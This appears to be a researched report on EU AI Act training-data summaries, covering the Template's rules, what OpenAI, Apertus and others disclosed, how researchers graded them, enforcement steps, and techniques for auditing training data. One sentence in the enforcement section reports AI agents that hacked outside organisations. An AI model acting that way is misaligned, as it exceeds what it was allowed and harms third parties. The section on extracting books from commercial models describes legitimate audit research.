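| Domain | Text (GB) | Images (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo-sharing site | 1 | 299 | 300 |
| Stock-image site | 1 | 199 | 200 |
| Encyclopedia | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Newspaper | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| 16 smaller sites, each | 5 | 20 | 25 |

A tenth of 20 domains is two, and a tenth of the content is 100 gigabytes, which the photo-sharing site alone exceeds. Doing both calculations separately for text and images gives four possible lists.

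| | All content together | Text and images separately |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the domains by number | Photo-sharing site, stock-image site | Photo-sharing site, stock-image site, encyclopedia, newspaper |
| The biggest domains holding a tenth of the content | Photo-sharing site | Photo-sharing site, encyclopedia |

The newspaper appears on only one of the four lists, even though it supplied about a fifth of the text. Images dominate here because the table measures size in gigabytes. Open Future gives the opposite example, in which text makes up most of the data and the sources of images and video are left off the list. For a given measure of size, the volume reading never gives a longer list than the number reading, because the biggest tenth of the domains always holds at least a tenth of the content.

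The requirement is better interpreted as 10% of the number of domains, because the alternative limit for small firms is a count of 1,000 names and the European Commission's FAQ refers to the top 10% "of all domains" scraped. It is less clear whether to separate the modalities. The Template calls for a list compiled "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". A list with two image sites and no text sites hardly seems representative, but the Commission gives no formula for combining gigabytes of images with tokens of text.

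The list could be very long for a real crawl. *Top scoring URLs using MEDU by MMLU Subset*, an analysis of web data for training, counts about 29.4 million page addresses from 1.95 million domains. A large provider listing a tenth of those domains would name about 195,000, while a small firm would list only 1,000. (The 5% option gives a shorter list only for crawls of fewer than 20,000 domains.) The Template would produce a somewhat lower count because it groups all parts of a site under one main domain name. A blogger on a shared platform would therefore find only the platform's name. A large provider can also omit the smallest 90% of domains, such as a single artist's portfolio.

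### Datasets inside datasets

The word "dataset" is ambiguous because one dataset can contain another. Hugging Face built its FineWeb dataset from Common Crawl, then selected part of FineWeb to make FineWeb-Edu. If a provider trains on both FineWeb datasets, it uses some pages twice, and the total size of its training data depends on whether it counts them twice.

Under the Template, filtering a pre-packaged collection does not create a new dataset, so a provider cannot filter Common Crawl and report the result under an unfamiliar name. But a filtered version published by a third party, such as FineWeb, is itself a pre-packaged collection, and a provider could presumably name it without mentioning Common Crawl. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), in *Sufficiently detailed?*, proposed using "data source" for the origin of the material and "dataset" for the processed and filtered result. Under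 their definitions, a provider would report both.

"Domain" is also ambiguous. Wettig (2025) uses it for a part of a dataset, such as all the text on one topic, and calls websites "URL domains". A summary that gives each domain's share of the data could therefore be broken down by topic or by website.

### Copyright at web scale

A provider can't realistically determine the copyright status of every item in a web crawl. Copyright arises without registration, so there is no complete register to check. One page may contain an article, a photograph and readers' comments, all with different owners, and a licence notice on the page may be wrong. A work's age may not be enough to determine its status, because protection in many countries depends on when the author died. At one second per page, a person working without a break would need about 86 years to look at the 2.7 billion pages in Common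 Crawl's April 2024 snapshot.

California's fifth topic avoids this problem because providers only have to state whether the datasets contain any protected material. The answer is yes for almost any large web dataset, so a rightsholder learns very little from it. The EU instead asks providers what they did about opt-outs, and the AI Office does not check whether individual works were in the training data.

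The European Parliament wants providers to go further and supply an itemised list of all copyrighted works used in training. Its resolution of 10 March 2026 passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt (2026) in *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*. In *MEPs issue report on copyright and AI*, SCL doubts that such a list is realistic. The resolution is not binding. Industry groups warned that stricter rules could impose crippling burdens on European technology companies, as Brussels Signal reported in *Tech industry sounds alarm over EP's report on AI and copyright* (2026).

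The objection is strong against a list that identifies which works are under copyright, but weaker against a searchable list of page addresses, because a crawler needs each address to fetch the page and can record it. Warso and colleagues point out that researchers have already built search indexes over large training collections. Rightsholders could use such an index to look for their own works, and the provider wouldn't have to determine who owned what.

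### What each side gained

The Commission consulted between July and September 2024 and received more than 430 responses. Rightsholders and civil society groups wanted providers to disclose all sources, work by work. Providers opposed disclosing individual works, web addresses, the precise composition of the data or specific processing methods. They argued that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities and damage their competitive position. In January 2025, the European AI Office presented its draft outline in *Template for summary of training data*, promising disclosure of "the ingredients but not the secret recipe".

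Open Future and the Mozilla Foundation worked with outside experts to develop the most detailed alternative, *Blueprint of the template for the summary of content* (Warso, Gahntz and Keller, 2024). The table compares it with the draft outline and the final Template.

| Information | Blueprint, September 2024 | AI Office outline, January 2025 | Final Template, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size | Total works, tokens and gigabytes | An amount for each modality | One of three bands for each modality |
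| Public datasets | Every dataset, with its share of the total | Names above 5%, plus total size | Names above 3%, no sizes required |
| Licensed data | Source and licence terms | Size for each modality | Yes or no, and modalities |
| Crawled domains | Top 5% or 100,000 for each modality, with weights | Top 10% for each modality | Top 10%, "representative" across modalities |
| Processing | Filtering, sampling, labelling and anonymisation | Opt-outs and removal of "unwanted" content | Opt-outs and removal of illegal content |

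Rightsholders and civil society groups won the list of domains and coverage of every stage of training. Open Future also credits its own work for the Template's categories of data source and the range of rights the Template recognises. Some of its later criticisms seem to have influenced the final version. In January 2025 it warned that a provider could split Common Crawl by language to stay below the 5% threshold, that this threshold was too high, and that using a single threshold would favour some modalities over others. The final Template bans splitting, lowers the threshold to 3% and applies it separately to each modality.

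Providers gained more in the final text. They don't have to disclose individual works, exact proportions or the names of licensors, and the final text omits the amounts for each source that were in the January outline. A coalition of authors', performers' and publishers' organisations called the Template and its two companion documents "a missed opportunity" in a joint statement on the website of European Visual Artists (2025).

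Providers have a stronger case for keeping the exact mix of sources secret than for withholding the total size of the training data. The mix could help a competitor copy a model, and few providers publish it. Total size is harder to defend as a trade secret, because most of the open-weight providers in Islam and Zaman's study disclosed it voluntarily. Reporting an exact total would also take little extra work, since a provider needs to know roughly how many tokens it has to plan a training run. Warso and colleagues also argue that secrecy favours established companies, because smaller competitors can't see which sources are worth licensing.

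Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe the final drafting of the Template as a closed process and say they couldn't learn why the Commission included some fields and left out others. They also found that the narrative fields led providers to present similar information in very different forms, which made summaries hard to compare. They recommend more structured questions, a guide to what each field should contain and a central website for all the summaries. The Commission has said it will revise the Template where experience shows a need.

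## What providers have published and how regulators responded

OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on the EU market on 23 April 2026 but dated the model's training-data summary 29 July, four days before the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty to publish one. The duty applies from a new model's first day on the market, so the summary seems to have been about three months late. Many other providers also waited. Researchers had found only five summaries in January 2026, but 39 by 7 August.

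### OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is a seven-page document that follows the Template field by field. OpenAI ticks the highest size band for all four types of data: over 10 trillion tokens of text, over 1 billion images, and over 1 million hours each of audio and video. It says its answers also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but doesn't list them.

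The only public dataset OpenAI names is Common Crawl, and it doesn't say which snapshots it used. It also reports using public datasets of images, audio and video, but names none of them. Under the Template's 3% threshold, that answer is complete only if OpenAI used at least 34 public datasets of each type, because 33 at 3% each come to only 99%. That is possible, and the AI Office could check by asking OpenAI for the list.

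OpenAI names no domains in the field for crawled domains. It describes kinds of site instead, such as patent repositories, government resources, "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals". The Template's "top 10%" rule is ambiguous, but every reading of it requires at least one domain name.

Several other answers are vague. The Template asks whether the provider has licensed data commercially from rightsholders, with boxes for yes and no. OpenAI ticks neither and adds a third box, "Other", explaining that its partnerships "may include" rights to display content or access to archives. A journalist whose newspaper has a deal with OpenAI can't tell from this whether the deal covered training. OpenAI names GPT-5.4 as a source of synthetic data but says it also used "specialized internal and third-party models", without naming or describing them. It says its measures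 against illegal content "may include" keyword rules and automated classifiers, so readers can't tell which ones it applied to this model.

In its training-data summary, OpenAI identifies its crawler as GPTBot and gives the collection period as roughly 2018 to December 2025. It says GPTBot is designed to obey robots.txt, the file in which a site tells crawlers what they may copy. A website owner can therefore block GPTBot from now on, but can't find out whether OpenAI has already trained on the site. OpenAI also discloses that it trained on users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs.

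### Why Apertus could disclose more

Apertus is a family of open models from the Swiss AI Initiative. Blankvoort and colleagues gave its training-data summary the highest scores of the five they assessed in January, 92.9% for transparency and 97.1% for usefulness. The table compares that summary with OpenAI's. The Apertus column is based on the researchers' score card, which lists the follow-up questions on private, crawled, user and synthetic data as not applicable, implying that the answer to each opening question was no.

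| Field | GPT-5.5 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl, no snapshots given | Full marks, including for links and versions |
| Private data | Yes, from unnamed third parties; "Other" for commercial licences | None |
| Crawled domains | Kinds of site, no names | No crawling of its own |
| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | None |
| Synthetic data | Yes, from GPT-5.4 and unnamed models | None |

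Apertus did less well on the general section, which includes the size bands and the description of languages. It scored 75% for transparency there, and the researchers deducted points in some fields for irrelevant material.

The form was easier for Apertus to fill in because the project trains only on datasets other people have published, which it can name and link to. It has no crawl to rank by domain, no confidential contracts and no users' conversations. Disclosure also carries less commercial risk for Apertus, since rivals can already download both the model and the public data. Companies that run their own crawlers face a legal risk as well. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and listing Reddit in Anthropic's summary would have given Reddit evidence. AIAL found no information about scraped domains in that summary.

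Some commercial companies score higher than OpenAI on AIAL's current list. The German company Aleph Alpha has an A+ for transparency for its Kolibri-1 model, compared with a C+ for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Adobe has a B+ for usefulness for its image generator Firefly, compared with a D+ for GPT-5.5.

A summary can get a high grade without giving readers much information about the data. Bria AI trained its image model Bria 3.2 only on licensed material. Its summary scored 94.7% for usefulness in January, even though the Template let the company leave out every licensor's name.

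### How the researchers searched and graded

Blankvoort and Harshvardhan Pandit work at AIAL, and Maximilian Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funded the study. They used search engines and AI chatbots to look for summaries, then checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, but found no summaries from any of them. They eventually found four with the help of an index of open-source models. They also assessed a "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 that resembled the Template, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the document the AI Act requires.

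The researchers grade each summary on transparency and usefulness. Transparency combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness. Usefulness combines accessibility (how easily people can find and navigate the document) and comprehension (whether the intended readers can understand it).

To produce the grades, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (*Development of a Quality Assessment Framework*, 2026) divided the Template into 242 questions and gave each a weight from 1 to 25, according to how important they considered the information. An answer earns the full weight if it is sufficient, half if it is partly sufficient and nothing if it is insufficient. The score is the points earned as a percentage of the points available on the questions that apply. A score of 95% earns an A+, 90% an A, 80% a B+, 75% a B, 60% a C+, 50% a C, 40% a D+ and 25% a D.

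The list of crawled domains carries the highest weight. Four questions, worth 25 points each, cover whether the list exists, is accurate, is easy to access and is readable. The first two count towards transparency and the others towards usefulness, so a provider that names no domains can lose 50 points on each scale. The loss lowers the usefulness grade more because fewer questions count towards it, which helps explain why OpenAI's usefulness grade is lower than its transparency grade.

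| January 2026 | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct (SpeakLeash) | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 (Bria AI) | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B (Hugging Face) | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The paper describes the overall score as an average of the eight section scores, but the published figures instead match the method on the project's website, which adds up the weighted points across the whole document. Averaging the sections would give Apertus about 95.2% for transparency, which would raise its grade from an A to an A+.

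Microsoft scored low because it left out sections and gave answers that didn't address the question. For example, when asked whether it had used public data, the company replied that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Bielik's summary lost points because it referred readers to research papers for details that belonged in the summary.

### What a low grade means

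The researchers think a low-quality summary probably does not meet the AI Act's requirements, but this is their own reading of the law, and the AI Office has not adopted their grades. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test the framework with rightsholders, regulators or providers. One researcher scored each summary and another checked the result, so no two people scored the same summary independently.

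Parts of the scoring go beyond the legal duty. It treats the Template's optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that volunteer more. One question, worth 20 points, asks whether the provider named more domains than the Template requires. Another asks for the web addresses of individual works, which the Template does not require. A provider could therefore answer every compulsory question properly and still lose many points.

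A detailed but false summary could also earn an A, because the researchers assume that answers are correct unless something in the summary contradicts them. The grades are best used to find vague or missing answers, which anyone can then compare with the Template. OpenAI's list of domains, for example, is empty, which is a problem however much weight a grader gives it.

### From five summaries to 80

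In August, AIAL counted 39 summaries and made a preliminary list of 20 models that it thought should have had one but didn't. Its page now lists 80 summaries and 46 models without one. The researchers have graded 64 of the summaries.

The rise from 39 to 80 overstates how much new information providers have released about current models. Microsoft published 20 of the 80, and several of these cover older models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, that don't need a summary until August 2027. The list of missing summaries is also incomplete. It includes no models from Alibaba or Moonshot, although AIAL criticised Chinese providers in August for publishing almost nothing, having found a summary from only one, MiniMax. Tencent, ByteDance and DeepSeek have since appeared on the list.

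Only four of the 64 graded summaries have an A or A+ on both scales. Two are from the French company Pleias, and the other two are for Apertus and Luciole Base, a model from the open project OpenLLM France. Forty-four have a C or lower for usefulness. All six of OpenAI's graded summaries, including the one for GPT-5.5, have the same pair of grades.

Google has the most models on the missing list, with 14, though its broad family summary may be meant to cover some of them. IBM has four, all from its Granite family, despite earning the highest score ever on the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A company can disclose a lot voluntarily without producing the document that EU law requires, or at least without putting it where researchers can find it.

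Some summaries were hard to find. The AI Act expects the summary to appear alongside the model, but AIAL found OpenAI's on a general help page about the Act and several others almost by accident. Among the 39 summaries it knew of in August, it found none that named the specific websites the provider had crawled. Mistral didn't name its crawlers, so site owners can't block them by name. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for Grok described no measures against child sexual abuse material.

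Providers have offered little public explanation. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. The researchers also contacted the four providers whose summaries they had identified. Only Apertus had responded by the time they wrote the paper. It accepted the problems they had found and promised to take them into account in its next summary. (The summary for Apertus v1.5 has a B+ for transparency, slightly lower than the first one.)

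Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticized the delay. It quoted Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which described training data only in broad categories, and argued that the Template's faults did not entitle providers to ignore it.

### From a request to a fine

From August 2025, the AI Office could talk to providers about compliance but could not compel them to answer. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these technical dialogues as officials' "first tool of choice" and says they will continue. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, found the approach very cooperative during that first year.

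Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to a model for testing, order corrective measures and impose fines, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) sets out. It can also restrict a model's availability or have it withdrawn from the market. For any company with worldwide turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of that turnover rather than €15 million.

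The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported two groups of questions. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. Separately, the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they complied with EU copyright rules. It did not name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether they had received requests.

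Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had written about copyright to developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal questions on the subject. By that account, a company that published a vague summary and replied to the questions could have avoided a request. The first round seems to have dealt mainly with developers that failed to publish or reply, and the AI Office has yet to show how it will treat a document like OpenAI's, which answers every field but omits some of what the Template requires.

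The procedure from here has several steps:

1. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider before making a request, under the European Commission's *Article 91*.
2. The Commission sends a request stating its legal basis, its purpose and the information required.
3. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request, and a company that ignores this one risks a fine for failing to respond.
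4. If the answers point to a breach, the Commission can evaluate the model or require the company to take specific measures.
5. As a last resort, it can fine the company for the breach itself.

The requests come before any decision to open a formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have announced a fine or a finding of breach over a training-data summary. In October, however, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations.

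The Commission is also preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft procedural rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart the five-year period for imposing a fine, up to a limit of ten years. For example, if the period began in August 2026, a step taken in August 2030 would extend it to August 2035, and further steps could extend it again, but no later than August 2036.

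The AI Office may need that time. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that 40 of the Office's staff work on AI safety, and the hacking cases will presumably occupy many of them. But spotting an empty list of domains takes very little work, and AIAL has already done much of it. The AI Office has also opened complaint and whistleblower tools, so rightsholders and employees can report faults directly.

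### Would a better list be enough?

Better enforcement would produce fuller lists of sources, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that these would make companies accountable. He argues that knowing a dataset's contents reveals little about why the company included them or how anyone could contest the choice. Web crawlers are his main example. Companies don't disclose how their crawlers discover pages or decide which to collect first, and a list of domains would not reveal this. Existing research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites.

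Orr also criticises dataset documentation in general, arguing that people build datasets through a series of improvised decisions and then describe the process as if it had been orderly. His earlier research supports the claim about improvisation. Orr (2024) interviewed dataset creators and found that their datasets reflect personal judgments and trade-offs made under technical and organisational constraints.

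His objection matters less to rightsholders than to researchers. Phelan's British petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had 10,463 signatures while it was still open, asks for a legal duty to disclose the copyrighted works used in training. Its aim is to let creators find out whether a company used their work, defend their rights, bargain over licences and receive fair payment. All of this depends on knowing what the company used, and a photographer negotiating a licence, for example, would gain little from also knowing why it chose her pictures. In its reply of 27 August 2026, the British government accepted that greater transparency about training content can help rightsholders assert their rights, but it committed only to looking at best practice.

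Rightsholders can also demand too much. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposes AB 412, a California bill that would require developers to list the registered copyrighted works they train on. In a June 2026 post on Techdirt, he notes that the US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list to check against. Software companies can also register code without making it public. Requiring a list of domains instead would avoid this problem.

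Researchers studying bias have more reason to agree with Orr. If a model handles a regional dialect badly and its summary lists few sites in that dialect, the crawler may have missed others, or a quality filter may have removed their text as badly written. These problems need different remedies, but the list would look the same, and the Template doesn't require providers to explain their quality filters.

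Even so, researchers need the list first, because nobody can challenge a company's reasons for using a source without knowing that the company used it. In Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, a researcher similarly argued to a US advisory committee that basic information about data sources is not enough for full accountability but is necessary for other forms of regulation to work.

Companies required to give reasons could write plausible ones after the fact. Orr criticises this habit, and companies already write vague prose in the Template's narrative fields. There is also no agreed format to adopt. *From Reflection to Repair* (2026), a review of 59 academic works on dataset documentation tools, found that the tools' creators pursued transparency in radically different ways and tended to offer overly general tools based on their own needs. Regulators could more easily check records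 that engineers make as they work, such as the rules a crawler followed and the share of text that each filter removed in each language.

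## Checking a training-data summary from outside

The researchers who graded the published summaries accepted most answers without checking them. Outsiders can go further by testing the model itself, either statistically or by trying to make it reproduce a particular text. Such tests can sometimes show that a provider left something out, but they can't show that its list is complete. To confirm that the list is complete, someone has to see the training data or the provider's records.

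### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training data. It works because training makes the training text more probable to the model. A high probability isn't enough on its own, since any competent model gives a high probability to a famous quotation or a very simple sentence. The tester therefore compares the model with a reference model, ideally one trained in the same way on the same data but without the text:

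score = (average log-probability per token under the tested model) − (average log-probability per token under the reference model)

If the two averages are −2.00 and −2.10, the score is 0.10. The tester picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it.

A stronger version, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA), uses many reference models, half of them trained with the text and half without. The tester records each model's loss on the text, which is its average penalty per token, and fits a bell curve to each half. The score is then:

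LiRA score = p_in(loss of the tested model) ÷ p_out(loss of the tested model)

Here p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at the tested model's loss. A score of 5 means this loss is five times as likely for a model trained on the text as for one that wasn't.

The true-positive rate is the share of training texts that the test correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. Researchers often combine them into one figure, the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

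Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested how well LiRA works on language models in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When the models trained once on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for the largest. More passes through the data raised the AUC of a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. A rightsholder could not realistically train even one reference model on the scale of a current commercial model, let alone the 128 that Hayes and colleagues used in their main tests.

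In the newer paper *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a late, 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen at random, to the training data. The institute's own run gave the tester a nearly perfect reference because it used the same data in the same order apart from these substitutions.

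The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair added once. In 85.4% of pairs, the added document gained more probability than its partner. But the average difference was only about 2% per token, and it varied a lot between documents. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test identified 3.8% of the added documents. Adjusting each score for the noise in that document raised this to 8.8%.

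Detection also depends on the type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the unadjusted test caught 52% of posts from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers from arXiv. Repetition raised the detection rate for papers to about 41% with four copies and 79% with eight, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs.

Larger models don't solve the problem. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried 18 existing tests on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The best test had an average AUC of 0.68, and performance stopped improving between 13 and 32 billion parameters.

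Fine-tuning can leave a much clearer trace than pretraining. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) presents a new test that identified 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small older model, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Membership inference may therefore be more useful for checking a company that fine-tunes a model on a small private dataset than for checking the provider that pretrained it.

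### Why most hits can be wrong

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, most of a test's hits can be wrong if few of the candidate documents were in the training data. Suppose an investigator tests 10,000 documents, of which the provider trained on 1,000. A test that flags 5% of those 1,000 and 1% of the other 9,000 gives 50 true hits and 90 false ones. Only 50 of the 140 hits, or 36%, are right, and the test misses 950 documents that the provider used.

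The general formula is:

share of hits that are right = (TPR × p) ÷ (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates, and p is the share of candidates that were in the training data. With the 3.8% detection rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, 79% of hits are correct if p is 50%. The figure falls to 17% if p is 5%, and to 0.8% if p is 0.2%. An investigator usually doesn't know p, because the test is partly meant to find it out.

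Looking only at the highest scores doesn't remove the errors either. Hayes and colleagues tested LiRA on a pool of texts, half of which were training data. Of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be training data, 287 were not.

### The missing control group

Researchers can measure false positives in these experiments because they know what was in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can do so for a commercial model. To measure the false positive rate, a rightsholder would need to see how the same model behaves when trained without the disputed text, but the provider keeps its data and methods secret, and retraining would be far too expensive anyway.

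Testers often use newer texts as a substitute control group, because a model can't have trained on an article published after the model's training data was collected. But newer articles mention different events and people, so the test may detect when a text was written instead of whether the model trained on it. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some tests changed by up to 0.42.

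Even unpublished drafts can mislead as a control, because people write about the version that was published. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the books would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to one about Leo Osborne, because it would have trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about Harry Potter.

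Banaei and colleagues similarly found that arXiv papers they had left out of the training data became more probable, apparently because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This gain was almost twice the extra gain from training on a paper itself. When they compared 13 of the omitted papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly indicated in over 99.9% of trials that the model had trained on the papers.

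Providers could also defeat the tests deliberately. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) considers a developer that paraphrases copyrighted text before training on it. The tests depend heavily on exact wording, so paraphrasing makes the use of the work hard to detect.

### Testing whole collections

Testing a whole collection of documents together averages out the noise in individual scores. In an example from *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), a writer who suspects that a company trained on her books compares them with similar writing that she has never made public. Banaei and colleagues needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting use, at a 5% risk of a false alarm, when they used a nearly perfect reference model. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was an earlier published version of the model.

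This method resolves the objection about noise but not the one about control groups. The private texts must be statistically similar to the published ones, and few newspapers keep a stock of finished but unpublished articles. The Harry Potter problem also remains for any work that other people quote and discuss, so the test is more convincing for an obscure archive than for a bestseller.

Failing to detect a collection doesn't show that the provider left it out. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces a separate test for absence, called PRISM. The tester starts with a reference model known not to have trained on the collection, then trains a copy of it on the collection while also training the copy to imitate the model under investigation. The tester then ranks the documents by how difficult they are for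 each of the three models. If the investigated model's ranking is closer to the reference model's than to the copy's, that is evidence that it never trained on the collection.

PRISM can work with as few as 100 documents. A provider could use it, for example, to support a claim that it had excluded a licensed database. But the tester must find a suitable reference model and get the investigated model's token probabilities, which only some commercial services supply. A provider that used just a few documents from the collection might still pass the test.

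### Planted marker texts

Rightsholders can avoid the control-group problem by planning ahead. Suppose a publisher generates 1,000 random strings of characters, picks one at random, hides it in its web pages and keeps the other 999 secret. Once a model comes out, the publisher ranks all 1,000 strings by how probable the model finds them. If the model never trained on the published string, that string has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top 10. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule:

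false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ N

N is the number of possible strings, and k is the lowest rank that counts as a hit. The rule holds because the publisher chose the string at random and nobody is likely to quote or discuss it.

Researchers have tested planted markers on real models. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) describes planting marker texts in the training data for CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 3 trillion tokens. The markers made it possible to detect use of a text in a model that would not otherwise have memorised enough of it. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) spreads a random marker across a collection of documents and finds the method feasible on a model with 176 billion parameters. Markers became harder to detect as the training dataset grew, but not if the model grew with it. *Subtle Injection for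 Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes less noticeable markers and reports an AUC of 0.892, but only in simulations.

Markers can't help with anything a provider copied before the publisher added them. A provider may also remove them, intentionally or not, when it strips hidden text from web pages or deletes repeated passages.

### Extracting memorised text

Getting a model to reproduce a long, distinctive passage word for word avoids the control-group problem, because a model that never trained on a copy would be very unlikely to produce the passage by chance. Researchers usually test for this by giving the model 50 tokens of a known text and checking whether it produces the next 50 exactly.

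In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only long, nearly word-for-word passages. They recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. Across the eleven copyrighted books, most attempts recovered 10% or less.

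A low extraction figure is weak evidence about what the training data contained. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4% may reflect OpenAI's safeguards more than what the model had memorised. Hayes and colleagues also found that a text can be detected as training data even when it can't practically be extracted. They could not practically extract any of the 713 training texts that LiRA correctly flagged, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

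Extraction doesn't reveal where the provider got the text, either. A recovered novel could have come from a licensed copy, a pirate site or a public dataset, and each belongs in a different part of the training-data summary. A model's ability to summarise a book is weaker evidence than extraction that it was trained on the book's text. Authors suing OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarise their books, but Zhang and colleagues note that a model could do this after training only on web pages about the books.

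Extraction also matters in court. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a German court has ruled that text memorised in a model can itself be an infringing copy, although that decision was under appeal when they wrote. In two American cases, the judges noted that the authors who sued had not produced compelling evidence that the models could reproduce their works.

### Searching open training data

When a provider publishes its training data, outsiders can search it. The indexing system Infini-gram sorts every position in a collection by the text that follows it, so software can find any phrase without reading the whole collection. Shi and colleagues used it to search all of OLMo 2's training data for 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens). They treated a document as unused only if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams appeared in that data.

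Before their experiment, Banaei and colleagues searched 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo 2 data with a different tool. They replaced 156 of the documents they had picked as new because each shared a passage of at least 40 words with that data. Neither search would reliably find a paraphrase.

Outsiders could search the Apertus training data this way because the project used only published datasets, but they couldn't search the pages that OpenAI's crawler collected. A search also can't show that the provider trained on the published files, or that it used no other data.

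### Proof of training data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check that a model really came from a declared dataset. Their method uses hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Changing a single character of a file gives a completely different hash. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the provider hashes every item of data, joins the hashes to a random number and hashes the result.
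2. The final hash is the seed for a public random-number generator, which sets the model's initial weights and the order of the data.
3. The provider saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training.
4. Afterwards, the auditor receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and recalculates the seed to check the initial weights and the order.
5. The auditor tests a sample of the data on nearby checkpoints. Models temporarily fit the data they have just trained on unusually well, so each checkpoint should show this effect for the data that came immediately before it.
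6. The auditor retrains the model between a few suspicious pairs of checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the provider's.

The seed makes it hard for a provider to fake a training history. If the provider removed one book from the declared dataset after training, the seed would change and the declared data order would no longer match the checkpoints.

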